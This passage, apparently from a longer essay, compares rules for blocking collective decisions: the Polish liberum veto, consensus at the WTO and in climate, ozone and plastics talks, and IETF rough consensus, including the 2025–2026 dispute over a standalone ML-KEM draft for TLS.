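The nobles could legally get around the veto by forming a confederation, a league for a particular purpose that decided by majority. A single deputy could not stop a Sejm that met as a confederation. In 1696 a deputy broke up the session that was preparing the election of a new king, and the others revived it almost at once by forming a confederation.

A confederation was therefore a fallback rule, and Krick's argument about fallback votes suggests that it should have removed the single deputy's power. But it did not take effect automatically when an ordinary session failed. Somebody had to organise it and be strong enough to defend it, and its leaders could then outvote everyone else. Nobles who suspected the king of wanting absolute power had good reason not to make confederations routine. Perłakowski agrees with the historian Henryk Olszewski that no political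 force under the two Augustuses wanted to introduce majority voting.

Russia also used confederations. In 1732 its envoy had orders to break up the Sejm or, if he failed, to organise a confederation against the king, and Russia sponsored confederations in 1733, 1767 and 1792. In 1773 it wanted a confederated Sejm to approve the first partition, in which Russia, Prussia and Austria each took part of the country. The deputy Tadeusz Rejtan tried to stop the confederation from forming. Russia, which claimed to defend the veto, demanded that the other deputies ignore him and threatened to abolish the state. Kosińska suggests that this may have been the only time a deputy used the veto as its admirers imagined, with one honest man opposing colleagues who had been bribed or frightened.

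Abolishing the veto took two attempts. Zielińska's *Jak liberum veto „wygórowało” w Rzeczypospolitej* describes a speech from May 1764, after the death of Augustus III, in which the future chancellor Andrzej Zamoyski urged the Sejm to adopt majority voting. Reforms over the next two years introduced it for most economic and tax matters. According to Kosińska, the reformers succeeded partly because Russia's long-serving envoy was ill and his replacement was inexperienced. Catherine II of Russia then forced the Commonwealth to restore the veto. A confederated Sejm that met from 1788 abolished it in the constitution of 3 May 1791. Russian and Prussian troops occupied the country, and in 1793 another confederated Sejm approved a second partition under duress.

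### Did the veto ruin the Commonwealth?

The case against the veto is strongest for 1738 to 1748, when the Sejm repeatedly discussed a larger army and the taxes to pay for it. A commission had prepared a plan before the 1738 session, and draft tax laws were ready in 1740, but nothing passed. During the Seven Years' War, from 1756 to 1763, foreign armies used the country as they pleased. Poland's neighbours put much effort into preserving the veto, evidently because they thought it mattered.

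The veto also has defenders. Roháč (2008), in *It Is by Unrule That Poland Stands*, credits the Commonwealth's institutions with protecting the nobles' freedom and property, accommodating their religious differences and restraining the king. He argues that unanimity made some sense for a religiously divided nobility and that historians have blamed it too much, but he concedes that it left the state weak against foreign threats. His argument fits Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning that people need a high threshold when a decision could do them great harm. Li, Roland and Xie (2023), in *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers*, reach a similar conclusion with a formal model in which only an individual veto against persecution removes the risk of violent struggles to control the government when a society has little cohesion.

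Chrząstowski's protest in 1650 is the kind of case that would support Roháč's argument, because a member of a religious minority used the rule to get a hearing. But the protection did not last. The Silent Sejm of 1717 passed laws against noble dissenters, and in the 1760s the reformers refused Catherine's demand to give them equal political rights. The Sejm already had a less destructive way to handle regional differences before 1652. It could exempt a region from a law that the region's deputies had not agreed to.

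The defence also fits a right to block one law better than a right to destroy a session. Perłakowski considers the second right, the liberum rumpo, the truly dangerous one. Grzeskowiak (2004) quotes two political writers of the time, Stanisław Dunin Karwicki and Stanisław Leszczyński, who praised the veto as a foundation of the nobility's liberty but wanted to limit it severely and abolish the right to break up sessions.

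War and plague are another possible explanation for the decline. In the seventeenth century the Commonwealth lost territory and suffered a Swedish invasion and repeated epidemics. Lewandowska-Malec puts population losses at up to 60 per cent and blames the wars on kings who pursued their families' interests. The same disasters impoverished ordinary nobles while a few magnates grew richer, which probably made deputies easier to hire. Much of this damage came before the rule of 1666, so the veto cannot have caused it. The veto better explains why the state failed to recover.

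By 1733, majority voting alone would probably not have saved the Commonwealth. That year a Russian corps of 60,000 men put Augustus III on the throne although most nobles had chosen his rival, and Russia later used force to undo both attempts to abolish the veto. Majority voting might have done more in the 1720s, when Augustus II could still sometimes complete a parliamentary session despite Russian and Prussian money.

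## Consensus among governments: world trade and UN environment talks

Any of the 166 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can block a decision by objecting to it. A deputy in the Polish Sejm had a similar power, but an objection in the WTO defeats only the proposal under discussion. The WTO administers the treaties that limit tariffs and other trade barriers, and it rules on disputes about them. Its members range from China and the United States to countries with fewer than 100,000 people.

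### A vote that hardly anyone calls

Under Article IX of the Marrakesh Agreement, the WTO's founding treaty of 1994, a WTO body has reached consensus if no member present at the meeting formally objects, so an absent member cannot block a decision. If consensus fails, members are supposed to vote, with one vote each, and a simple majority is usually enough. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that preceded the WTO, provided only for voting, as *Decision making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) points out. Governments gradually adopted consensus from the late 1950s and made it a formal rule in the 1994 treaty.

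WTO members have almost never voted. A 1995 ballot on admitting Ecuador was a rare exception. Each member has one vote, so countries with a tiny share of world trade could outvote the United States, the European Union and China together. Those three would probably ignore the decision, and a trade agreement is worth little without their markets. The International Monetary Fund avoids this problem by giving richer members more votes. Small WTO members also have a reason to avoid voting, because a country that helps outvote another can expect the same treatment later. Winning a vote might not achieve much either, since most amendments that change members' rights bind only the members that accept them.

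### From the green room to the full membership

A new agreement usually starts as a proposal from one or more members. A negotiating committee open to all members discusses it, led by a chair they have chosen by consensus. The chair meets delegations one at a time, in what negotiators call confessionals, to find out what each could accept if it had to. The chair then drafts a text based on these talks, with square brackets around the words still in dispute.

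The hardest disputes go to "green room" meetings, named after a room near the GATT director-general's office. The director-general or the conference chair invites perhaps 20 to 40 delegations. The largest traders always attend, along with countries that have a special interest in the subject and coordinators who speak for the African, Caribbean or least-developed members. No treaty rule determines who is invited, and there are no official minutes. The coordinators report the result to their groups, and the director-general presents it to a meeting of all the heads of delegation. At a formal session afterwards, the chair asks whether members can accept the text and declares it adopted if nobody objects.

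All members have the same right to object in that last session, but by then about 30 of them have settled most of the text. Any member that objects has to do so in public, often at short notice, and against a package in which every concession depends on another. Some poor countries have only a handful of diplomats in Geneva to follow dozens of committees. In Seattle in 1999, African, Caribbean and Latin American ministers objected to their exclusion from the small meetings and announced that they would not join a consensus. The conference collapsed. Organisers have since taken more care to invite group coordinators and report back. This helps countries whose coordinator shares their interests.

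### Bargaining by market power

Steinberg (2002), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power*, argues that equality under the consensus rule is largely a fiction. In what he calls law-based bargaining, states take the rules at face value. Each can refuse whatever would leave it worse off, so agreements harm nobody and divide the gains fairly evenly. In power-based bargaining, states also use threats and inducements from outside the rules, "invisibly weighting" the process. Market size matters most here. If a country sells half its exports to the United States and buys 1 per cent of American exports, either can cut off trade, but doing so would hurt that country far more than the United States.

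Steinberg finds that governments have opened rounds of trade talks through law-based bargaining and closed them through power-based bargaining. Governments lose little by putting every member's wishes on the agenda at the opening, because they take on binding obligations only at the close.

His main example is the Uruguay Round, which ran from 1986 to 1994 and created the WTO. Many developing countries did not want its agreements on patents, copyright and services. In the previous round they had been able to decline new agreements and keep their existing trade rights under GATT. In 1990 American officials devised a plan to prevent this, which some of them called "the power play", and the European Community came to support it. The United States and the Community would put all the agreements into one package under a new organisation, join it, and then withdraw from the old GATT. Any country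 that refused the package would lose its guaranteed access to their markets, the two largest in the world.

Nobody had broken the consensus rule, and every country kept its right to object. But blocking a decision is only as useful as the situation it preserves, and the two largest traders had arranged to end that situation by leaving. Countries that objected could not keep things as they were, unlike the minority in Buchanan and Tullock's hayride, who could at least keep the wagon where it was.

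Steinberg calls the result "organized hypocrisy". In his account, powerful states keep the consensus rule because it makes the outcome look legitimate and because they learn from open discussion what weaker states will accept.

The Uruguay Round is strong evidence that countries can use market power to get their way under consensus rules, but poorer countries also gained from the package. It phased out quotas on their textiles and created a court-like system for settling disputes, which many of them wanted as protection against American sanctions. Some would probably have signed without the threat. Making the threat also required the United States and Europe to act together at a time when they dominated world trade. They have rarely been as united since, and China and India now have large markets to bargain with.

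Weaker states have also learned to use the rule. States in a coalition can share experts, and a large trader cannot easily win them over one by one. At the WTO's 2003 conference in Cancún, Brazil, India, China and others formed a bloc on farm trade, while a large group of mostly African and Caribbean countries refused to negotiate on investment, competition and government purchasing. The conference failed, and the following year WTO members dropped all three subjects from the talks. In 2014 India held up an agreement on customs procedures for months until it received firmer assurances about its public food stocks.

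These victories were real, but blocking helped developing countries stop new obligations much more than it helped them get rich countries to cut farm subsidies. Developing countries' wider demands were part of the Doha Round, which began in 2001 and never reached an overall agreement.

### One empty court

All the members of the World Trade Organization have agreed on a few substantial measures since 1995: a customs agreement in 2013, an end to export subsidies for farm goods in 2015, and limits on fishing subsidies in 2022. The customs agreement lets poorer members set their own timetables and wait for aid before carrying out some of its rules, which gave them less reason to block it.

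The most damaging block was on appointments to the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court. The court should have seven judges and needs three to hear a case. The Dispute Settlement Body, in which every WTO member sits, appoints them by consensus. The United States blocked new appointments from 2017, and in December 2019 the number of judges fell below three. The court now has no judges, so a government that loses a case can keep the ruling from taking legal force by appealing.

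On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies on the WTO's appeals court, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). It was the group's 102nd such proposal, and the United States refused again. American officials argue that the court created rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and in October they listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

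The 132 are about 80 per cent of the membership, but they cannot call a vote, because the fallback to voting in Article IX does not extend to the Dispute Settlement Body, whose own rules require consensus. Other decisions of the same body are almost impossible to block. At the November meeting the United States also objected to Brazil's request for a panel of judges to examine new American duties on Brazilian goods, but it can block that request only once. If Brazil asks again at a later meeting, the panel goes ahead unless every member present, including Brazil, agrees to stop it. The treaty's drafters reversed the consensus rule for panels so that a government could not block a case against itself, but they kept the ordinary rule for choosing the judges.

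Whether this is capture depends partly on American motives. The United States can decide whether the court exists, against the stated wishes of most members, and as a frequent defendant it gains from the court's absence. But its complaint that the court overreached is a serious legal argument, and other governments that lost cases have also appealed to the empty court. The refusal to let the court work while members discuss reform is harder to defend on legal principle, because it makes everyone else's appeals wait for changes the United States wants.

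Some members have set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which they agree to send appeals against each other to arbitration. The United States has not joined, so the arrangement does not cover disputes with it.

### Deals among the willing

The other common way around a block is an agreement among only some members, known as a plurilateral, which binds only the countries that sign it. However, a plurilateral can become part of the WTO's rulebook only if all members consent, including those that don't want to join, and the treaty rules out a vote on this decision. In 2025, members twice failed to reach consensus on admitting an agreement on electronic commerce (Naidu, 2026, *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*). Its 66 participants have begun to apply it anyway, using some of the WTO's services.

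That led to a new argument over who had authorised the WTO's staff to help. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that the United States criticised the director-general for accepting the agreement for deposit, while the EU defended her right to do so.

Opponents such as India object even to plurilateral agreements that would not bind them. They fear that once rich countries can get the rules they want from a willing group, those countries will have less reason to bargain over agriculture with everyone else. Countries outside the group may also come under pressure to accept rules they had no part in writing, as happened in the Uruguay Round. Opposition is not always consistent. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) notes that the African, Caribbean and Pacific group says nothing good about plurilaterals,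 yet two-thirds of its members have joined the one on investment.

### Yaoundé and the argument over reform

The WTO's most recent ministerial conference, held in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, adopted a decision on fishing subsidies but closed without an overall declaration. It also failed to extend a ban on tariffs on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software, which members had kept renewing for 28 years. The United States wanted a long or permanent extension and Brazil would accept only about two years, according to Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026). Deadlock usually preserves existing arrangements, but this ban had an expiry date, so it lapsed even though both governments were willing to extend it. Either could have accepted the other's offer. Third World Network (2026), a group critical of rich countries' trade policies, therefore oversimplifies the ban's expiry when it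 concludes that a single member prevented the conference from producing results.

Members have spent much of the year since then discussing whether to change the consensus rule. Naidu, who works for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, finds praise for consensus in every proposal and attempts to narrow it in many. Australia suggests keeping the full right to block fundamental decisions but requiring only the absence of sustained opposition for procedural ones. Switzerland proposes an understanding that members will not block a decision that puts no burden on them. Argentina would make anyone who objects to a plurilateral agreement give written reasons, cite a vital national interest and prove it. India, the African Group and the group of least-developed countries want to leave the rule alone.

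The opponents are in a strong position, because an amendment to the consensus rule takes effect only if every member accepts it. Three-quarters of the members can adopt an official interpretation of the treaty, but not one that undermines the rules on amendment. Australia argues that the treaty already allows a vote when consensus fails, so only habit prevents one. African, Caribbean and Pacific countries reply that after three-quarters of a century the habit has become the rule. Naidu points out that members could settle this disagreement without amending the treaty.

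Even the reform that looks mildest, requiring reasons for an objection, would need someone to judge whether the reasons were good enough. A chair with that job would have much more power than today's WTO chairs, who only have to notice an objection. Small countries also have grounds to distrust "silence procedures", in which a proposal passes if nobody objects by a deadline. As Naidu observes, a delegation can then be counted as consenting because it lacked the staff to object in time.

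WTO reform is unlikely to come quickly. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) reports that in October members were still debating how best to discuss reform, and that they hope for some kind of outcome at the next ministerial conference, in 2028.

### Climate talks without a voting rule

The UN climate convention of 1992 required its parties to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus. Rule 42 of the draft offered several options for voting. Oil exporters opposed any vote on matters of substance, other countries disagreed about what majority to require, and the parties never adopted the rule. The countries that would lose most from voting could therefore prevent it from the start. Each year the parties apply the rest of the draft. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Belém Climate Change Conference* (2025) records that Brazil proposed doing so again at the 2025 conference in Belém.

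The parties also did not adopt a definition of consensus like the WTO's, which has left much to the chair's judgment. At the 2010 climate conference in Cancún, Bolivia alone objected to the final package, arguing that its emission pledges would allow disastrous warming. Under the WTO's definition, that objection would have blocked the package. The Mexican foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, let Bolivia speak, then replied that consensus did not mean unanimity and that one delegation could not veto what all the others wanted. She declared the package adopted, and most of the delegates applauded.

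Her ruling resembled rough consensus, except that she answered Bolivia's objection by pointing to how many countries agreed and did not address its claim about warming. The package did at least restore talks that had nearly broken down a year earlier in Copenhagen, where about half a dozen countries, including Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and Tuvalu, had objected to an accord that a small group of leaders had negotiated. The conference only "took note" of that accord.

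The record is mixed on whether chairs override only weak governments. The objectors in Copenhagen were mostly poor or small, but in Doha in 2012 the chair gavelled through a decision over Russia's protests. An overridden government can retaliate at later meetings. Russia did so the next summer by blocking the agenda of one negotiating body for its entire two-week session.

At the 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey, the president, Murat Kurum, said, "It seems that there are parties that object to this text," and declared that there was no agreement, according to People's Daily Online's *COP31 fails to reach consensus on Antalya Pact* (2026). The objectors included the EU, Britain, Norway, Panama, Belize, the Marshall Islands and Vanuatu, who thought the text too weak, particularly on fossil fuels. With so many objectors, Kurum could hardly have declared consensus as Espinosa did. The conference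 did adopt many less prominent decisions, as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports.

Accounts of who was to blame differ. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, accuse the EU of threatening to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. The campaigner Tony Goodfellow, in *The COP We Need #6* (2026), asks why the compromise had been based on what an oil exporter could accept. Both could be right, since oil exporters did not need to object in the final session if the drafters had already removed whatever the exporters would have opposed.

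Several of the objectors want majority voting, which would end each country's power to block. Panama used that power to press for the change, announcing beforehand that it would object to any outcome that did not open a way to decide by simple majority. But voting might not have helped Panama in Antalya. Chatterjee and Kung report that many developing countries and their groups were willing to accept the pact despite its faults. Developing countries are a large majority of the parties, so a simple majority might well have adopted the weak text over the objections of the Marshall Islands and Vanuatu.

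Reform is stuck for the same reason as in the WTO. The convention lets three-quarters of the parties adopt an amendment if consensus fails, and Papua New Guinea and Mexico have long proposed an amendment to permit voting. But the amendment would bind only countries that ratified it, and the parties must first agree to discuss it. *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026) reports that they left it "in abeyance" on the opening day in Antalya. A separate item on how the talks make decisions also ended without consensus and moves to next year's agenda.

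### The ozone treaty's reserve vote

Governments have accepted voting as a fallback in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. If the parties cannot agree to tighten the limits on a chemical already covered, they can do so by a two-thirds vote that includes most of the developed and most of the developing countries voting. The tighter limits then bind every party without further ratification. In practice, the parties have always made these changes by consensus.

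| Talks | If consensus fails | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| WTO | In most matters, a vote with one vote per member | Almost never |
| Climate convention | No agreed rule for ordinary decisions | Chairs override objectors or drop the text |
| Montreal Protocol | For tighter limits, a two-thirds vote with a majority in both groups of countries | Never |
| Plastics treaty talks | A two-thirds vote, which some governments dispute | Never |

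The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Within five years, the parties agreed to end nearly all of this use by 1996. They have since phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty covers, and the ozone layer is recovering.

The possibility of a vote can influence a negotiation even if no vote is held. A country that expects to lose has reason to accept a concession beforehand, while others still want its consent. Krick makes a similar argument about fallback votes in the EU. But the WTO also has an unused voting rule, and no member settles for fear of a vote. The way the rules are designed probably explains part of the difference. The Montreal rule prevents rich and poor countries from outvoting each other as groups, while the WTO's would let members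 with little trade outvote those with most of it.

Still, ozone was a much easier problem than climate change. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could profit from selling substitutes. No country had to replace its energy supply. Rich countries set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, and the treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join.

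The protocol's later history suggests that these advantages mattered more than the vote. In 2009 some countries proposed extending it to hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs and do little harm to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. India, Gulf states and others resisted formal negotiations for years. Countries reached agreement only in 2016, in Kigali, with later deadlines for those that had resisted most and a promise of money. The comparison is imperfect because adding new chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. But the same institution, with many of the same negotiators, moved much more slowly once the problem involved cheap cooling in hot countries. The reserve vote probably helped speed up cuts that most governments could already afford.

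### The plastics treaty

Governments have been negotiating a treaty on plastic pollution since 2022. The draft rules of procedure allowed a two-thirds vote on matters of substance as a last resort. At a meeting in Paris in 2023, Saudi Arabia, Russia, India and others objected to this rule, and the dispute took up much of the first two days. It ended with a statement recording that members disagreed about the rule, and nobody has called a vote since.

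Talks that were supposed to finish the plastics treaty failed in Busan in late 2024 and again in Geneva in August 2025. The main dispute is over production. About 100 countries want the treaty to address the growth of plastic production, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit and want it to focus on waste. The Chilean diplomat Julio Cordano became chair of the talks in February 2026, and they will resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

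A vote would not necessarily produce the treaty the 100 want. If 180 countries voted, a two-thirds majority would be 120. The 100 alone would win only if at least 30 of the other 80 abstained. Even then, the treaty would bind only countries that chose to join, and the largest oil producers could stay out. The threat of a vote might still improve the bargaining position of the 100, since their opponents can now get what they want by waiting.

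Without that threat, much depends on the chair's drafts. Cordano has written a guide for negotiators that includes optional wording to exclude plastic production from the treaty's scope, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. Environmental groups accuse him of siding with the oil producers. He answers that everybody has to be able to accept the final treaty. If so, he has little choice but to include options that the most reluctant governments could accept. Delegates are due to discuss the guide in the second week of December 2026.

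## Rough consensus at the Internet Engineering Task Force

Chairs at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) have a written guide to declaring agreement over an objection, which requires the group to answer the objection first. Patricia Espinosa had to improvise when she overrode Bolivia's objection in Cancún. The IETF writes many of the technical rules that computers use to exchange data, including those for web pages, email and the encryption that protects both. It began in 1986 and has no members. Anyone can join its mailing lists and object to a proposal, and nobody has to use what it publishes.

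### How a body without members writes standards

The IETF divides its work among more than 100 working groups, each with a charter that defines its task. Someone posts a draft, and the chairs ask the group whether to adopt it as a shared project. Participants then argue over it on a public mailing list, sometimes for years. The IETF also meets three times a year, with well over a thousand people attending in person or online. But groups are supposed to make final decisions on the list, where people who could not attend can object.

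When a draft seems finished, the chairs issue a last call, which sets a deadline for remaining objections. As the consensus callers, they then declare whether the group has reached rough consensus. Area directors appoint the chairs, and each director supervises a set of working groups. The directors also make up most of the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which has about 15 members. The IESG holds a second last call, open to the whole IETF, and any IESG member can hold up a draft by identifying a specific problem. A draft that gets through becomes an RFC ("request for comments"), which may be a standard or only give information. About 200 RFCs appear each year, and the numbering, which started in 1969, is close to 10,000.

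Someone who thinks the chairs have misjudged a discussion complains first to them, then in turn to the area director, the IESG and the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), another committee of senior engineers. The IETF draws ten volunteers by lot from its regular participants to select the IESG's members, and no more than two of the ten may have the same employer. A company would therefore find it hard to fill the IESG with its own staff, but it can much more easily send employees to a working group.

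### How five people can outweigh a hundred

*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014; RFC 7282) gives the fullest guidance on rough consensus. It advises chairs to ask whether anyone cannot live with a proposal, and why, rather than whether everyone is happy with it, because engineers usually have some reason to prefer another. If an objection reveals a real fault, the group changes the proposal. If the group has considered the objection and has a good answer, the chair can declare rough consensus even though the objector is unconvinced. The chair should explain the decision to the objector, who can appeal.

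An objection still needs an answer after the objector gets tired of making it. In Resnick's view, a participant who says "do what you want" has only given up, and the fault he found is still there. Two participants also cannot reach consensus by each dropping an objection to the other's proposal, since the standard would then contain both faults. Trade negotiators, who are dividing gains, routinely reach consensus through such exchanges, but engineers need a protocol that works.

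At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for one option and then for the other. A show of hands would give the same information, but Resnick thinks people are more likely to mistake it for a vote. The chair uses the hum to decide where to start the discussion. If option A gets a much stronger hum, the chair can ask its opponents what is wrong with it, and one fatal flaw would still be enough to reject it. Some groups have tossed a coin to decide which proposal to discuss first. Hums can mislead, because some people hum louder than others and a strong hum can discourage a lone doubter from speaking.

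In one of Resnick's examples, 100 people say a protocol is ready, but a few reply that it will congest the network because it has no way of slowing down. If nobody answers that objection, there is no consensus. In another, all but one of about half a dozen experts agree on a well-understood algorithm. The remaining expert wants his own design, which runs especially well on his hardware. The others explain why they think the change is too risky. He then gets 100 people, mostly from his company, to write to the list in support. The chair asks each of them for new information and nobody has any. The chair may still declare rough consensus for the original algorithm, with five people in favour and 100 against.

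Resnick concedes that ignoring 100 people is probably the hardest decision a chair could face, and that an appeals body would struggle to review it.

Resnick's method works best when an objection has a factual answer, as the one about congestion does. Often, though, everyone understands the objection, and people disagree only about how much it matters. He then lets the chair go ahead if the vast majority think the drawback is worth accepting, though he adds that even a vast majority is not strictly necessary. If no further fact would settle the question, the chair has little basis for a decision except how many people hold each opinion and how much they know.

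*Making Decisions in the IETF* (Nottingham and Resnick, July 2026) proposed a more formal procedure with three tests. First, the decision must be within the group's authority, which depends on its charter and on wider IETF decisions. Second, it needs substantial support, with no set percentage, and the chair may give weight to the views of people who would implement it. Third, the chair must deal with every objection. If one persists after full discussion, the chair either upholds it, which stops the proposal as it stands, or discounts it, for example because it repeats a point the group has already answered. The chair records the reason, and either ruling can be appealed.

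Nottingham and Resnick reject voting because anyone can take part in the IETF, so the side that recruited the most people would win. They argue that the IETF's legitimacy comes from its expertise and the success of its standards, and that it does not represent anyone. For the same reason, they say an objection should not succeed because of the objector's title or supposed expertise. They also say that chairs need consensus to publish a draft but not to adopt one. They present all this as existing practice, but a long dispute in one working group gives reason to doubt that everyone understood it that way.

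### An argument about a second lock

The dispute is about TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Two computers use TLS to agree on a secret key when they connect. A large quantum computer could break the conventional method, which relies on elliptic curves, so someone who records traffic today might be able to read it years from now. ML-KEM, which the American standards agency NIST approved in 2024, is a newer method designed to resist quantum computers. Many systems now use both methods together, a combination called a hybrid, so that an attacker would have to break both to read the traffic. The disputed draft explains how to use ML-KEM alone.

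The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein has opposed the draft from the start because new methods often fail. *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus* (Bernstein, 2026) gives the example of SIKE, another method meant to resist quantum computers, which companies tried on tens of millions of real connections in 2019. Researchers broke it in 2022, and one attack takes 11 seconds. The experiment had also kept the elliptic-curve method, so the failure did not immediately expose anyone's data. Bernstein compares keeping that method to wearing a seat belt and says it adds almost no overhead.

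Some supporters want simpler software with only one method to maintain, and others have customers who require ML-KEM alone. Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, notes that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, already offers ML-KEM alone, but users have to switch it on. With an RFC, programmers would have instructions for using it correctly. The RFC would be informational, and the official registry would mark the method with an N, meaning that the IETF has made no statement about its suitability. The main hybrid gets a Y, for recommended, and is on the way to becoming a standard, according to the IESG's *Protocol Action* (2026).

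### Fifteen months of calls and appeals

On 1 April 2025 the chairs of the TLS working group asked whether to adopt the draft. Two of them, Sean Turner and Joseph Salowey, handled the decision because the third, Deirdre Connolly, was the draft's author. They declared consensus on 15 April, six and a half hours before their own deadline, and gave no reasons. Bernstein counts 22 people in favour, two of them conditionally, and seven against. He argues that three-quarters is not general agreement, and that most supporters wrote a line or two without responding to the objections.

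No one ruled on the substance of Bernstein's complaint for more than six months. In June, Paul Wouters, the area director, declined to process it, partly because Bernstein had included a statement refusing the IETF the right to publish modified versions of his text. The Internet Engineering Steering Group's *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025) supported Wouters and did not consider whether the chairs had judged consensus correctly. On 17 October 2025 the chairs placed Bernstein's messages under moderation for 30 days because of what they called disruptive behaviour.

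After a second appeal, the IESG (2025) decided that the question deserved an answer and asked Wouters to provide one. He had taken no part in the IESG's handling of the appeal, but he had apparently already given his view of the chairs' decision, calling it "very obvious" in an April message in *WG Adoption Call for ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3*.

Wouters agreed with the chairs within hours. He counted 23 people in favour, six against and one ambivalent. His figures differ from Bernstein's only because he included Connolly and classed one reluctant participant differently. He also addressed the arguments, writing that nobody had found a basic flaw in ML-KEM, that there was a market for using it alone, and that publishing the document would at least let the IETF control the warnings in it. Bernstein objected that this still did not answer his complaint point by point.

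The group then had to decide whether to publish the draft. In December, Salowey (2025) reported in *WG Last Call* that most participants fell into three camps. The largest wanted to publish it as it stood, a significant number wanted changes, and a small but vocal group opposed publishing it at all. The chairs found no consensus and asked for text on the reasons to prefer the hybrid. A second last call ended in February 2026 with the group almost evenly divided. Andrew Lee, an opponent whose appeal for support prompted Dukhovni's reply, puts the count at 22 to 21 against publication. According to Lee, the chairs never published a count, and they later called a third round.

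On 19 July the chairs declared rough consensus. Salowey put support at "roughly 7/10" among people who had already been taking part or had demonstrated expertise, according to *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026). Within hours Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's team on post-quantum cryptography, asked for the numbers and how they were weighed. Salowey replied the next day that the messages were public, that no specific threshold defined rough consensus, and that the chairs "do not intend to release any further detailed analysis".

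| Decision | Opinion in the group | What the chairs declared |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption, April 2025 | 22 to 7 in favour, or 23 to 6 | Consensus |
| First last call, November 2025 | Largest camp in favour, many wanting changes | No consensus |
| Second last call, February 2026 | 22 to 21 against, by an opponent's count | A further round |
| Third last call, June–July 2026 | About 7 in 10 in favour, within a subset | Rough consensus |

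The IESG's *Last Call* (2026) then invited comments from the whole IETF until 13 August and said a decision would follow within a few weeks. Bernstein wrote seven of the 20 replies on the TLS list. Melnikov reviewed the draft for the IETF's security directorate and found it ready (*draft-ietf-tls-mlkem-09 ietf last call Secdir review*). No announcement of a decision had been found by early December, so the outcome is uncertain. Bernstein also opposed a companion document on ML-DSA, a post-quantum method for digital signatures, which the IESG has approved (*Document Action*).

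### What the record supports

Bernstein blames the US National Security Agency (NSA), which he believes is trying to buy the IETF's endorsement of weaker encryption. The agency intercepts foreign communications and also sets encryption rules for American military and intelligence systems. He quotes NSA officials who said they did not expect to support hybrids in those systems and were looking for products that use ML-KEM alone. A Cisco employee wrote that the company would implement it because "that's what they're willing to buy". Staff from the NSA, NIST and the NSA's British counterpart, GCHQ, supported adoption. Bernstein's suspicion has a precedent, since a leaked NSA budget listed influencing encryption standards as a goal, and the agency had promoted Dual EC, a random number generator with a hidden weakness, through several standards bodies.

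Olson's argument about small groups with much at stake also applies here. A supplier can pay an employee to answer one last call after another, while an independent objector has to find time for each. Bernstein complains that repeated calls shifted the burden of responding onto dissenters.

Dukhovni thinks the objectors have confused whether using ML-KEM alone is wise with whether a correct description of how to do it should exist. In his view, blocking the document would at most delay the practice while damaging the IETF's reputation. Demand also came from outside the NSA. Ivezic reports that standards bodies for mobile networks and wifi wanted a stable reference. In the discussion that Salowey closed in December, John Mattsson of Ericsson said he needed the shortest version of ML-KEM because some older network equipment blocks the longer messages of the existing hybrid.

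Opponents also brought in outsiders. Lee urged subscribers to a different mailing list to write in before the deadline and pointed them to instructions on Bernstein's website. Grosof, a professor in another field, joined the TLS list only to object, but gave reasons. Gutmann (2026), who calls using ML-KEM alone "a really bad idea", wrote in the same thread as Dukhovni that both sides had tried to stack the vote and had gone well beyond Microsoft's campaign for its document format.

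Some objections changed the draft. Usama Sardar, who asked both sides to stop repeating old arguments, had pressed for a formal analysis of the method's security. He said a later version resolved his technical objections. In July Jacob Appelbaum warned that ML-KEM reveals raw output from one computer's random number generator to the other. Dukhovni quotes another participant, Nico Williams, as saying that an argument like this could by itself make the last call fail. Dukhovni dismissed the argument as scaremongering, but the next version of the draft included a warning about the issue.

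The record shows influence on the process, but not capture of it. The NSA openly created demand for ML-KEM on its own, and at least one supplier gave that demand as its reason for implementing it. The agencies' own employees made little difference to the count, since without the three whom Bernstein identifies as working for the NSA, GCHQ and NIST, support for adoption would have been 19 to seven, or 73 per cent instead of 76. How many of the other supporters were protecting sales to the American government is less clear. There is no public evidence that the chairs acted on anyone's instructions, or that the NSA knows of a weakness in ML-KEM. Chairs determined to force the draft through would probably not have sent it back in December.

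The chairs' handling of the last round is harder to defend. Resnick's guidance requires them to explain why they are setting an objection aside, and citing a fraction does not explain that. Tanja Lange, another cryptographer, had written on 6 July that none of her concerns had been answered. Favouring people with "demonstrated expertise" is a reasonable defence against recruits, but the chairs did not say who qualified. Favouring them also fits poorly with the principle in Nottingham and Resnick that an objection should be judged on its merits, whoever makes it.

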